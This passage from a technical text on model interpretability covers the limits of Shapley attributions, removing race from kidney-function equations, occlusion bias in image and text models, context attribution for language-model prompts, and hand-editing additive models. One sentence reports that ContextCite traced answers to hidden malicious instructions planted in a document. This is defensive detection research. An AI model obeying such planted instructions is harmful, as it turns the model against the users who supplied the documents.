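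Fernández-Loría and colleagues found this in real data. They trained a model on loans from Lending Club, a peer-to-peer lender, and simulated a system that refuses applicants whose predicted chance of default is above 20%. For one refused applicant, they considered only the loan amount and annual income. Each had a Shapley value of 0.5, and changing either one alone would have reversed the decision. They then made the cutoff 2.5 percentage points stricter, so that the applicant needed both changes. Both Shapley values were still 0.5. A search for counterfactual explanations, which are changes that reverse the decision, distinguishes the two situations.

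In one of their constructed examples, the feature with the largest Shapley value for the score never affects the decision. In another, a feature whose Shapley value for the decision is zero can reverse that decision.

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a more general result about methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores for all the features add up to the difference between the output and the average output. It is linear if, in a model that adds up one curve per feature, each feature gets the score it would get from its own curve alone. Shapley values as SHAP computes them meet both conditions, as does Integrated Gradients, which is commonly used for neural networks.

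An example with one feature shows why such scores can mislead. If missed payments stay at 2 and the population has incomes of 20, 40, 60 and 80, the loan formula gives −1.8, −1.0, −0.2 and 0.6. The average is −0.6, so an income of 40 gets a score of −1.0 − (−0.6) = −0.4. A network could return the same four outputs, and so give the same score, even if its output fell from −0.8 to −1.2 between incomes of 35 and 45. A rise in income from 40 to 45 would then lower the network's output by 0.2, while the formula's output would rise by 0.2. If the population also included other incomes between 35 and 45, the network's outputs elsewhere could offset the effect on the average. An additive model could behave the same way, but a reader could see the fall in its curve.

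The theorem covers anyone who uses only these scores to decide between two kinds of local behaviour, such as an output that rises with income and one that falls. Let sensitivity and specificity be their chances of being right about each kind, in the worst case over all the models that behave that way. Then

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Tossing a coin achieves 0.5 for both, so the scores guarantee nothing better than guessing. The proof needs two assumptions:

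- The feature can vary continuously around the person's value, and some of the population used for the average lies outside the range in question.
- The class of models is flexible enough to combine the local behaviour with straight-line pieces elsewhere, as ordinary neural networks are.

This is a worst-case result, so it leaves open how often the scores mislead in practice. Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and tested whether the scores could predict if raising a feature would raise the output. Shapley values and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost all of the tests, partly because the researchers took a higher score as evidence that raising the feature would raise the output. That reading fails even for the loan formula. The experiments are therefore good evidence against the usual way of reading the scores, but only the theorem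 rules out a reliable alternative for flexible models.

The theorem does not apply to linear models. Someone who knows that the model is linear can divide −0.4 by the applicant's distance from the average income, −10, and recover the weight of 0.04. The theorem also does not apply to the gradient, the slope of the output at the person's exact record, for small enough changes.

The most general way around this problem is to run the model many times on changed records. This works if there is a known limit on how steeply the output can change. In one example with ten features, about 20,000 runs are enough to detect over 90% of the models that respond to a 5% change, with no false alarms. If the assessor has already chosen a single change to test, one extra run is enough.

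### Removing race from the kidney-function equation

Hospitals have had to choose between two ways of withholding a feature from an equation that affects millions of patients. Doctors judge kidney function by the glomerular filtration rate (GFR), which is how fast the kidneys filter blood. Laboratories usually estimate it from creatinine, a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys filter poorly. The standard American equation, from 2009, used creatinine, age, sex and race, and multiplied the estimate by 1.159 for Black patients. Its developers had found higher average creatinine in Black participants than in others with the same measured GFR. Critics objected that race is a social category and that using it ignores the diversity within each group.

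Some hospitals dropped the race coefficient and left the rest of the equation alone. This is the same as setting missed payments to zero, since it gives every patient the value for someone who isn't Black. In *New Creatinine- and Cystatin C–Based Equations to Estimate GFR without Race*, Inker, Eneanya and colleagues (2021) compared dropping the coefficient with refitting the equation without race on the original 8,254 participants. They tested each version on 4,050 other people with directly measured GFR. The table gives the median error in millilitres per minute per 1.73 m² of body surface.

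| Equation | Black participants | Other participants | Gap between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 equation with race | 3.7 too high | 0.5 too high | 3.2 |
| Race coefficient dropped | 7.1 too low | 0.5 too high | 7.6 |
| Refitted without race | 3.6 too low | 3.9 too high | 7.6 |

Refitting halved the error for Black participants and introduced an error for everyone else, but the gap between the groups stayed the same. The omitted-variable formula explains most of this. The researchers fitted the equation on a logarithmic scale, where the race adjustment is a constant added for Black patients. If race were unrelated to the other features, refitting would add 31.5% of that constant for every patient, because 31.5% of the original participants were Black. Estimates would then rise by about 5% for other patients and fall by about 10% for Black patients. Dropping the coefficient without refitting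 lowers Black patients' estimates by about 14%.

Inker and colleagues also varied the share of Black participants in the fitting data from 0 to 100%. This changed the error in each group but not the difference between the groups' errors. Income could partly replace missed payments in the loan formula, but creatinine, age and sex contain too little information about race to replace it in this equation. According to *Bias and Accuracy of Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimating Equations in the US*, a separate study by Hsu and colleagues accounted for several other influences on creatinine, and the systematic errors persisted.

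Underestimating kidney function can lead to a false diagnosis of kidney disease or rule out drugs that are unsafe for people with poor kidney function. Overestimating it can delay a diagnosis or expose a patient to those drugs. Equations without race that also used cystatin C, another substance in the blood, were more accurate and had a smaller gap between the groups than those produced by either way of withholding race alone.

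Laboratories have not all chosen the same equation. *Kidney Function Assessment in African American Patients* reports that a task force of two American kidney organisations recommended that all US laboratories adopt the refitted equation immediately. According to the review *CYSTATIN C*, the European federation of clinical laboratories still supports the 2009 equation without separate values for Black patients, because Black people make up a smaller share of European populations. That equation's error is small for most European patients, but in Inker and colleagues' data it underestimates Black patients' kidney function more than the other versions do.

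## Withholding part of the input from a neural network

An assessor can withhold part of an image or a text much as they would a column of a table. They run the network on the whole input and record the output, such as the probability that a photograph shows a dog. Then they blank one patch of the image or one word of the text, run the network again and record how much the output changes. By repeating this for every patch or word, they can rank the parts by how much blanking each one changes the output.

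If the output is a written answer, the assessor can count how often it changes. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) gives an arithmetic example. Kalinda can add 4 pieces a minute to a 360-piece puzzle, her mother works half as fast, and the model must work out how many hours they need together. The model answered 1 in all five samples. When the researchers removed the request for hours, it usually answered 60, the time in minutes. When they instead removed the puzzle's size and the speeds, it guessed a small number of hours. A guess of 1 would count as no change even though the model could no longer calculate the answer, so counting changed answers can understate how much a part matters.

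### What to put in the gap

Many image networks can't process a picture with a hole in it, so the assessor has to fill the gap. With text, the assessor can also delete the withheld words, because a shorter text is still valid input.

| Replacement | What the network receives | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Black or grey pixels | A flat square | The square can look like an object |
| Blur | Colours and rough shapes | Much of the information remains |
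| Mask token | A placeholder for the word | The network may never have learned to ignore it |
| Deletion | A shorter text | Deleting "not" reverses the meaning |
| Sampled replacement | A plausible word chosen by another model | The new word adds information of its own |

The choice can reverse a ranking. Suppose a network adds up the brightness of three patches of a photograph, each from 0 for black to 1 for white, to judge whether it was taken in daylight.

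| Patch | Brightness | Change with black | Change with mid-grey | Change with white |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sky | 0.9 | −0.9 | −0.4 | +0.1 |
| Wall | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 |
| Road | 0.2 | −0.2 | +0.3 | +0.8 |

When black replaces the withheld part of the image, the sky has the largest effect and the road the smallest. White reverses the order. The wall is already grey, so replacing it with grey makes it seem not to matter at all.

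Real networks are just as sensitive to the colour used to blank patches. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) tried eight colours on ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier. For each colour, they ranked the patches with LIME, which blanks many random sets of patches and fits a linear model to the outputs. The lists of top patches for different colours agreed barely more than random lists would.

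### The reaction to a strange input

Colour matters this much partly because a blanked image is unlike the images the network was trained on. Jain and colleagues blacked out parts of a photograph of a flatworm, and ResNet-50 classified the result as a crossword puzzle, a jigsaw puzzle or a cliff dwelling, depending on which parts they removed. Across many photographs, its answers shifted towards a few classes such as mazes, crossword puzzles and cartons, apparently because it was classifying the pattern of black squares.

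*Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) shows a brain scan that a network correctly labels "tumor". Blacking out patches away from the tumor changes the network's label to "healthy", although the tumor is still visible.

The measured change therefore combines the effect of the lost information with the effect of the blank itself. If blacking out a patch lowers the predicted probability of a tumour from 0.9 to 0.5, the lost information might account for 0.1 of the drop and the black square for 0.3, or the other way round. Jain and colleagues found that the effect of the blank can be much larger than that of the lost information. They removed the patches that LIME ranked highest for ResNet-50 and, for comparison, randomly chosen patches. The network's predictions flipped at about the same rate in both cases, so the test could not distinguish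 LIME's explanation from a random one.

### Removing and retraining

An early remedy was to train a new network on blanked images, so that blanks are no longer strange to it. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, used this to compare methods that rank pixels by importance. Their test, remove-and-retrain or ROAR, has four steps:

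1. Rank the pixels of every training and test image with the method under test.
2. Replace the top-ranked share, such as 90%, with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images.

A better ranking should remove more of the useful information and so lower the accuracy further.

On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, ResNet-50 had an accuracy of 76.68%. When the researchers replaced a random 90% of the pixels, its accuracy fell to 0.5%. A new network trained on images altered in the same way reached 63.53%. The remaining tenth of the pixels therefore held enough information to recover 63 of the 76 points lost, so most of the original fall occurred because the altered images were unlike those ResNet-50 was trained on.

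Three common ranking methods did worse than a random ranking in this test, although they had looked effective when the network wasn't retrained. VarGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared, which combine the rankings from many noisy copies of an image, did far better than random.

Some of that success may have come from the shape of the removed area. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) blurred these methods' importance maps. Blurring a map can't add information about the network, yet it improved the score in 76 of 81 comparisons. A blurred map selects solid areas instead of scattered pixels, and solid areas are harder to fill in from their surroundings. When 90% of each bird photograph was removed as one random block, a retrained network's accuracy was 5.3%. When the same share was removed as scattered pixels, it was 62%. Hooker and colleagues had also noticed that their two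 winning methods seemed to remove whole objects.

Retraining also means that the test examines a different model, as refitting the loan formula did. Suppose a network recognises a species of bird by its beak, though the wings would identify it equally well. If an assessor greys out every beak and retrains, the new network learns to use the wings and its accuracy hardly falls. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained network is a different model, and *GANMEX* (2020) says the test is more an indicator of which features matter in the dataset.

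### Training one model to handle gaps

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, questioned both Hooker and colleagues' reasoning and their remedy of retraining. Hooker and colleagues had argued that without retraining, nobody can tell whether the strange input or the lost information caused a drop in performance. Hase and colleagues replied that for a given trained model the cause is clear, because replacing the words changed the output. Retraining on inputs with the replacement would produce a different model.

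Their own objection starts from people's expectation that a word's importance reflects what the model learned from its data. Suppose developers train a model to judge the sentiment of single words, then measure each word's importance by swapping it for a mask token. The training data never contained the mask token, so the model's response to it depends mostly on the model's random starting values and on settings the developers chose. Every importance score compares the model's response to a word with that arbitrary response. This argument is stronger than Hooker and colleagues' because it applies even to an assessor who cares about only one model.

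To find out which replacements were least strange, Hase and colleagues trained ten copies each of BERT and RoBERTa, the standard text classifiers of the time, on two tasks. They then removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the words at random, in five ways. The models stayed most accurate when the researchers replaced the missing words with a mask token or blocked the network's attention to them. On one task, deleting the words lowered RoBERTa's accuracy by up to 4.7 points more than blocking attention did, and replacing them with zeros lowered BERT's by up to 10.5 points more than the mask token did. Accuracy was regularly more than 10 points lower with sampled replacements, even though they produce the most natural text. This may be because a natural word can be evidence for the wrong answer, in which case the lower accuracy is weak evidence of how strange the text was.

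Their remedy was to train the model on incomplete texts as well. For each training text, they added a copy with 50–95% of the words missing and the same correct answer, so the model learned to predict the answer from the remaining words. This lowered accuracy on complete texts by only 0.7 points on average across six datasets. On texts with gaps, accuracy rose by up to 22.9 points, and the choice of replacement made almost no difference. Unlike remove-and-retrain, this method produces a single model that developers can both use and test.

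The remedy also works for images. Jain and colleagues retrained ResNet-50 with half of the patches removed at random, and blanking out patches then changed far fewer of its predictions. Vision transformers, which treat an image as a set of separate patches, hardly needed this retraining. The researchers could leave patches out instead of painting over them, and the prediction usually stayed the same or changed to a related one, such as "sea slug" for the flatworm. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) shows the same difference between vision transformers and ResNet-50 on its own examples. Madsen and colleagues took the same approach with the language model Steerling-8B.

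Developers who cannot retrain a network may be able to correct its outputs instead. Sridhar and colleagues fitted a linear adjustment to the network's class scores to make its answers for partly blanked inputs match its answers for complete ones. Across medical images, texts and tables, this often reduced the bias from blanking as much as retraining did, though retraining was still best on brain scans. Because the adjustment is fitted to restore the original answer even when the blanked part held the evidence, it could hide some of the real loss of information. The study also tested a tree ensemble with built-in support for missing values, and using that support made the bias worse on two datasets, so a model that accepts missing values doesn't necessarily treat them as neutral.

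### Sufficiency and comprehensiveness

Sufficiency and comprehensiveness, the two measures described earlier, are the usual checks on a list of important words. If *p* is the probability of the model's original answer, the scores are

sufficiency = p(whole text) − p(listed words only)

comprehensiveness = p(whole text) − p(text without the listed words)

Suppose a model is 90% confident that "The plot is thin but the acting is superb" is a positive review, and an explanation lists "acting" and "superb". With only those words, the model is 85% confident, so sufficiency, the drop in confidence, is 0.05. Without them it is 30% confident, so comprehensiveness, the drop in this case, is 0.60. Low sufficiency is good because it means the listed words are almost enough to support the answer on their own, while high comprehensiveness is good because it means the explanation has left out little of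 the evidence.

Strange inputs can make both scores look better than they should. Hase and colleagues used random search to look for the best sets of words in a task about whether one sentence follows from another. For ordinary models, the average sufficiency was −1.5 points, meaning they were more confident with a fraction of the words than with all of them. For models trained on texts with gaps, it was 15.4 points. The ordinary models scored better because it was easier to find a strange fragment that pushed their confidence to an extreme, not because they were easier to explain. The scores are therefore comparable only between explanations of the same model, with the same replacement for withheld words.

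### Tracing an answer to parts of a prompt

People often give a language model several documents and ask a question about them. An assessor can find out which passages the answer relied on by deleting passages and running the model again. The strangeness of the altered input is probably a smaller problem here, because a prompt with one fewer document is still ordinary.

Deleting one sentence at a time takes as many runs as there are sentences. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, reduced the number by deleting many at once:

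1. Split the documents into sentences.
2. Delete a random set of sentences, each with a 50% chance.
3. Calculate the probability that the model would write its original answer from what is left.
4. Repeat with other random sets.
5. Fit a linear model that predicts the log odds of the answer from which sentences were present, with a penalty that sets most weights to zero.

Each sentence's weight is its score. In one example with 98 sentences, 32 runs were enough because only two sentences mattered much. When a document contained hidden malicious instructions, the method identified them as the most influential passage more than 95% of the time.

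An assessor can check such scores by deleting new random sets of sentences and seeing whether the scores predict which deletions hurt the answer most. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (Trinh, Zhu and Szyller, 2026) reports tests of ContextCite on Llama 3 8B. The rank correlation between the predicted and real effects was 0.97 for questions about a single article and 0.87 for questions that require facts from several articles.

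Other methods estimate the effect of deleting each part alone with less computation. *AttriBoT* (2024) runs the deletions on a smaller model, but the smaller that model is, the less closely its results match the original's. In *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026), Liaw, Mehta and colleagues proved that under a stability assumption the number of runs doesn't have to grow with the length of the prompt. It is proportional to √log(1/ε) / ε, where ε is the error the assessor will accept, so halving the error slightly more than doubles the runs. They also proved that no method can do fundamentally better, but they have tested theirs only on a small retrieval task.

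### When parts work in combination

The effects of deleting one input at a time can mislead even when they are measured exactly. Suppose the lender gives a language model a bank statement and a credit report, each of which shows that the applicant missed 2 payments. The model refuses the loan if it sees either document. The table shows the log odds of a refusal when the model sees both documents, either one alone, or neither, together with the predictions of a linear model fitted to these four cases.

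| Documents in the prompt | Log odds of refusal | Linear prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 3 | 4.5 |
| Bank statement only | 3 | 1.5 |
| Credit report only | 3 | 1.5 |
| Neither | −3 | −1.5 |

Deleting either document alone changes nothing, so single deletions give both a score of zero. The linear model gives each document a weight of 3, which correctly shows that both are relevant but wrongly predicts that deleting one would make a refusal less likely. An exact formula needs a term for the pair: −3, plus 6 for each document present, minus 6 if both are present.

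Words combine in the same way. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "Her acting never fails to impress". Methods that score words separately list "never" and "fails" as two positive words, although the sentence is positive because the two appear together.

Testing every combination is impossible, since 98 sentences have about 3 × 10²⁹ of them. Usually only a few combinations matter, and SPEX relies on this. It chooses which parts to delete using an error-correcting code, a method for recovering messages sent over noisy channels, so that changes in the output can be traced to the combinations that caused them. SPEX works for inputs with about 1,000 parts, whereas earlier methods for combinations could handle about 20. It predicted the effects of new deletions up to 20% better than methods that score each part separately.

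SPEX still needs about 20,000 runs to find combinations of up to five parts among 100. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) cut this roughly tenfold in *ProxySPEX*. They noticed that when three words matter jointly, smaller groups of those words usually matter too. Tree ensembles in which each tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones are good at finding such patterns, so ProxySPEX fits one to the language model's outputs on inputs with random parts deleted, then extracts the important combinations from the trees. Its predictions were about 15–25% better than those of a linear model with one weight per part.

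Some of these experiments used single words as the parts and deleted about half of them at random. The remaining text is not an ordinary prompt, so the problem of strange inputs arises again. A good score in these experiments shows that the explanation predicts the model's behaviour on texts with many missing words, which is weaker evidence about how the model processes the complete text.

### When the model already knows the answer

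If a model learned the contents of a manual page in training, removing the page from the prompt will barely change the answer, and the page will score close to zero. Trinh and colleagues tested this by training three models on cybersecurity texts. They gave each model questions with six relevant passages, three of them from those texts, and ranked the passages by four methods before and after the training. The overlap between the two rankings was only 0.34 to 0.56, where 1 means identical. Two random rankings of six passages would average about 0.3 on this measure.

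Trinh and colleagues consider the change a failure, because a passage that supports the answer still supports it after the model has learned the same fact. Their objection holds if the assessor wants to know whether the passage supports the answer, but a low score is correct if they want to know whether the model needed the passage.

A low score also doesn't show that the model answered from memory. In *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026), a classifier labeled answers as coming from the prompt or from memory. When either source would have been enough, it attributed 87.1% of the answers to the prompt. Trinh and colleagues tried to use the removal scores to identify which passages the model had learned, and the best method was right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

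Passages can also contain overlapping information. For Qwen3-32B, the three passages that one method ranked highest were enough to recover the full accuracy gain from the documents, but deleting them lost only 44% of that gain because the other three supplied much of the same information. An assessor should therefore also run the question with no documents. If the answer stays the same, low scores for the passages don't show whether they support that answer.

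## Editing a simple model by hand

Correcting one behaviour of a simple model can be as easy as changing one number or redrawing one curve. Choosing the new number or curve is harder, because the data that produced the bad behaviour rarely show what it should be.

### The pneumonia model

In the mid-1990s, a large research project compared methods for predicting which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the rest as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate, but the researchers chose logistic regression. Another method had produced readable rules, one of which linked a history of asthma to a lower risk of death. The researchers assumed that the networks had learned the same pattern. They knew several ways to correct it, but had no way to find similar mistakes. For example, pregnant women, like patients with asthma, might have received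 better care, and a network could then have rated them as safe to send home.

In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), Caruana, Lou and colleagues fitted an additive model to one of the project's datasets. The dataset covers 14,199 patients, about 11% of whom died, and has 46 features, including age, medical history, blood tests and X-ray findings. They measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random patient who survived. On 4,352 test patients, the additive model had an AUC of 0.854, or 0.858 with ten added terms for pairs of features. Logistic regression had an AUC of 0.843, and two tree ensembles had 0.846 and 0.849.

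The additive model also gave asthma patients a lower risk, but this time the effect was visible in the asthma plot. Doctors had usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. The pattern was real, but a hospital that used it to decide whom to send home would withhold the care that had lowered these patients' risk. The plots also showed a lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, which the 1990s project had not noticed. Caruana and colleagues suspected the same cause.

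*The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice* (Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues, 2025) reports that the data came from inpatients at 78 American hospitals in 1987 and 1988. They include nobody who was sent home instead of being admitted, so no training method could have learned from them how asthma patients fare without hospital care.

There are three main ways to repair the model:

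| Repair | Effect on asthma patients | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Set the asthma term to zero | Their risk depends only on their other features | It may still be too low |
| Redraw the term so that asthma raises the risk | Their risk rises by an amount that experts choose | The data can't confirm the amount |
| Add the missing variable and refit | The new feature takes over the effect of better care | Someone has to have recorded it, and every other curve may change |

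Weld and Bansal suggested the last repair, which adds a feature for whether a lung specialist had recently seen the patient. They expected asthma alone to raise the predicted risk after refitting, but did not test this. The new feature must be known before the hospital decides. Admission to intensive care would explain the pattern better, but it happens too late to use as an input.

### The procedure on the loan formula

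An edit to an additive or linear model has six steps:

1. Find the suspect term by reading each weight or curve with somebody who knows the subject.
2. Decide whether the term reflects the world or the way the data were collected.
3. Change the term, along with any pair terms that contain the same feature.
4. Restore the average prediction by adjusting the intercept, the constant in the formula.
5. Compare accuracy before and after, overall and by group, on data that nobody used to choose the edit.
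6. Record the change and the reason for it.

The second step takes the most judgement. In the pneumonia data, the heart-rate curve has an odd shape because the hospitals coded normal or unmeasured rates as 0, which left no recorded values between 40 and 120. The drop in risk after age 100 is based on very few patients. Lengerich and colleagues write that a jump in the curve at a round number, or a fall in risk as a test result gets worse, often suggests an effect of treatment. In intensive-care data, for example, the risk of death was highest at moderately raised creatinine and fell at very high levels. The researchers checked treatment records and found that use of continuous dialysis rose sharply at 3 and 6 mg/dL. Such records support an edit much better than the odd shape of a curve alone.

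Suppose the lender discovers that one branch recorded missed payments unreliably and decides to remove missed payments from the formula. Setting their weight of −0.8 to zero raises the average score from 0.2 to 1.0, because the average borrower has 1 missed payment and no longer loses 0.8 for it. Lowering the intercept from −1.0 to −1.8 returns the average score to 0.2.

| Version | Formula | Average score | Our applicant's score | Income needed |
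|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | −1.0 + 0.04 × income − 0.8 × missed payments | 0.2 | −1.0 | 65 with 2 missed payments |
| Weight set to zero | −1.0 + 0.04 × income | 1.0 | 0.6 | 25 |
| Average restored | −1.8 + 0.04 × income | 0.2 | −0.2 | 45 |
| Refitted without the feature | −2.6 + 0.056 × income | 0.2 | −0.36 | 46.4 |

Without the fourth step, the lender would approve anyone who earned 25,000, a change unrelated to the fault it set out to correct. *Knowledge-Guided Machine Learning* (2025) edits an additive model that detects storm-cloud tops in satellite images, and notes that raising the intercept is equivalent to lowering the detection threshold. The lender could likewise keep the intercept at −1.0 and approve scores of at least 0.8 instead of 0.

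Software for additive models often does most of this work in advance by shifting each curve so that its average over the training data is zero. In that form, the loan formula is

*s* = 0.2 + 0.04 × (income − 50) − 0.8 × (missed payments − 1)

Deleting the last term leaves the average at 0.2. A redrawn curve may no longer average zero, in which case the intercept needs adjusting again. The average probability can also change when the average score does not. Two patients with log odds of −1 and −3 have an average risk of 15.8%, but if an edit gives both of them −2, the average risk falls to 11.9%. Anyone who uses the probabilities should therefore restore the average probability directly.

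Restoring the average is sometimes wrong. Suppose 10% of pneumonia patients have asthma and a hospital raises the asthma patients' scores by 0.5. Restoring the average would lower every patient's score by 0.05, although the hospital has no reason to think the other patients are safer than before.

Comparing the groups shows how the edit affects each group's scores, which a single figure for the whole population would hide. If the original formula was right on average, the edited one scores people with no missed payments 0.8 too low and people with 3 missed payments 1.6 too high.

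### Why editing differs from refitting

The edit leaves the income weight at 0.04. Refitting without missed payments raises it to 0.056 because income becomes a proxy for them, as the omitted-variable formula showed. In the earlier example with a correlation of −0.45, refitting increased the average squared error by 0.41, while the edit increases it by 0.51. The lender accepts the larger error to keep income from acting as a proxy for missed payments.

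An edit lasts only until the next fit. If the lender retrains on new loans and keeps missed payments in the data, least squares will probably give them a weight near −0.8 again. If it drops the column first, the income weight will rise. To keep the edited behaviour, the lender has to fit the formula with missed payments included, then remove their term and restore the average, so it must keep collecting a feature it doesn't want to use. It can use the recorded reason to check whether the edit is still needed. If the branch has fixed its records by then, the lender should drop the edit.

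Caruana and colleagues also warn that adding or removing features and retraining would change some of the remaining curves. Those curves would then need to be inspected again. Editing a term by hand leaves the other terms unchanged, so earlier inspections of them remain valid.

### GAM Changer

Editing a curve used to require programming, which excluded most of the people who could tell whether the curve was wrong. In *Interpretability, Then What?* (2022), Wang, Kale and colleagues introduced GAM Changer, a free tool that displays an additive model's curves in a web browser. A user selects part of a curve and can then:

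- drag it up or down;
- replace it with a straight line or a few equal steps;
- level it with its left end, its right end or its average;
- make it only rise or only fall, with the smallest change that achieves this;
- set it to zero.

As the user works, the tool recalculates accuracy for all validation examples, for those in the selected region or for a group such as women. Another panel shows how the people affected by an edit differ from everyone else. The tool logs each edit with a note on the reason, lets users undo it, and makes them confirm all edits before saving the model.

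Two physicians on the research team used it on two models. One model, based on 26,564 patients at a large hospital, predicted which children should receive treatment for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Its curve for breathing rate fluctuated at rates above normal. A physician made the curve rise steadily, but rejected a straight line because it would have erased a plateau at moderately fast rates. Those rates are common in children with asthma or bronchiolitis, who usually don't need sepsis treatment.

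The physician raised the predicted risk for very low blood pressure, even though those readings were probably errors, because missing a case of sepsis is worse than a false alarm. Wang and colleagues point out that in prostate cancer screening, where false alarms do more harm, the same reasoning could favour lowering the predicted risk. An edit can therefore depend on values as well as medical facts.

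In the other model, which was for pneumonia, the team removed the effect of asthma and raised the predicted risk for patients over 100 to that of slightly younger patients. The age edit affected 28 validation patients and turned two correct predictions into false alarms, but it lowered overall accuracy by only 0.0004. The panel of affected patients also showed that a disproportionate number were women, which the overall accuracy could not show.

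Seven data scientists, four of them from finance, then tried the tool on a model of loan repayment in sessions of about an hour. On a seven-point scale, they gave it an average of 6.1 for ease of use and 7 for enjoyment. They had volunteered through the message board of a software library for such models, so they were probably already favourable. The study did not measure whether their edits improved anything.

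Participants disagreed about how to handle a pattern in which the model gave applicants with almost no debt a lower chance of repaying than those with a little. Five participants thought this made sense, since people without debt may have little experience of loans. Two of the five raised the score anyway, one of them on the grounds that having no debt shouldn't count against people. A third wanted to ask finance experts first, and a fourth kept the trend. One participant considered it more objective to retrain the model until it learned the expected pattern. But retraining until a curve looks right also imposes a preference, and leaves a less clear record of it than editing by hand.

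### Later edited models

*Development and validation of an interpretable 3 day intensive care unit readmission prediction model* (Hegselmann, Ertmer and colleagues, 2022) gives the most detailed later account. A German hospital team built an additive model to predict which patients would return to intensive care, or die, within three days of leaving it. Two senior physicians and the model's developer spent four hours reviewing its 85 curves and pair terms, about three minutes on each. They had agreed beforehand on four reasons to remove a curve or term: unfair disparities, artefacts of data collection, conflict with medical knowledge, and effects that nobody could interpret.

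The team found problems in 33 terms and removed 18. Five of these concerned a blood-clotting test that the hospital had changed in 2019, so the learned curves no longer applied. The team could not have discovered this from accuracy figures from before the change. It also removed all five pair terms because it could not work out their clinical meaning.

AUC on held-out patients rose from 0.646 to 0.680, which Hegselmann and colleagues take as a sign of better generalisation. But the model had already scored 0.681 before they added the pair terms, so the improvement probably came from dropping those terms rather than from the physicians' judgement of the other curves. They also report that the team tended to invent explanations for curves without clear evidence, and relied more on the model when a curve was hard to interpret. They expect another team would have removed different terms.

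*Domain-informed explainable boosting machines for trustworthy lateral spread predictions* (Hsiao, Kumar and Rathje, 2026) redraws curves instead of deleting them. The model predicts where the ground spread sideways in the 2011 Christchurch earthquake. Its groundwater curve made spreading less likely where the water was very shallow, which contradicts the physics. Only 21 training sites had water that shallow, and only 2 of them spread, probably because of a missing variable such as soil type. The researchers replaced this and other implausible stretches with curves that follow the expected trend, and accuracy fell by 4–5%. The edited model may suit places with different soil, but the researchers can't confirm that by testing it on the same earthquake.

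Neither study reports results from routine use. Wang and colleagues planned to adapt the edited sepsis model for a large hospital and monitor it there, but no outcomes seem to have been published. The evidence so far shows that experts can find and change suspect terms, but not whether doing so helps patients or borrowers.

### Trees, rule lists and nearest neighbours

A leaf of a decision tree is the prediction at the end of a path, so changing it affects everyone who follows that path. If the lender changes our applicant's refusal in its small tree to an approval, it also approves people with 5 missed payments and no income, while still refusing someone with a clean record who earns 29. Lowering the income threshold for people with 2 or more missed payments from 60 to 40 is a better edit, because it affects only those of them who earn between 40 and 60.

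Removing missed payments from this tree is harder than removing them from the formula. The tree's first question is about missed payments, so deleting it leaves two income thresholds and no rule for choosing between them. The lender has to pick one or set a new threshold that keeps the approval rate the same.

In a rule list, deleting a rule passes its cases to the rules below. The first rule in the lender's list refuses anyone with 3 or more missed payments. Deleting that rule helps only people who earn at least 60, because a later rule refuses anyone with missed payments who earns less. Deleting the later rule instead approves everyone with fewer than 3 missed payments, whatever they earn. An editor should therefore run past cases through the whole list after each change. *Editable XAI* (2026) gave 14 people a tool for inserting, deleting and updating rules, with an accuracy indicator they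 could watch as they worked.

To edit a nearest-neighbours model, the lender corrects or deletes a stored example. If three of the five borrowers closest to our applicant defaulted, and one of those defaults was a clerical error, correcting it gets her the loan. The correction may also change the decision for anyone else who has that borrower among their closest five. Editing examples works well for fixing a wrong record but badly for setting a general policy. To ignore missed payments, the lender would have to leave them out when it measures how similar two borrowers are.

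### Errors, hidden biases and correlated terms

An expert can be wrong, and the usual accuracy test is a poor way to catch the mistake. The test patients in the pneumonia data received the same care as the training patients, so a correct edit to the asthma term could lower the model's test accuracy, just as an incorrect one could. A team can reduce the risk by asking a second expert to judge the curve independently, keeping the edit small and testing it on data from somewhere with different practices. For asthma, the best evidence would come from patients who had been treated less aggressively, but withholding care to obtain it would usually be unethical.

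Someone could also edit a model to hide a bias or favour a group. One data scientist in the GAM Changer study worried that anybody behind the model could add whatever relationship they wanted. Wang and colleagues accept that their safeguards cannot prevent malicious edits. A log helps only if an auditor can compare the edited model with the original, and an editor who works outside the tool leaves no log. But training can introduce the same biases unintentionally, and a visible edit is easier to challenge than a bias learned in training.

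Even an edit made in good faith can leave much of a term's effect in place, because correlated terms may have the same effect. In the lender's data, people with 2 missed payments earn 40 on average and people with 1 earn 50. The original formula gives the two groups average scores 1.2 apart. After the edit, a gap of 0.4 remains because of income alone, and refitting would widen it to 0.56. In the pneumonia model, an asthma patient who also has chronic lung disease would still get the reduction for lung disease after the asthma term is removed. In both cases a plot of the edited term shows only a flat line, so an assessor also has to compare the model's average outputs for the affected groups.

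## Editing a neural network

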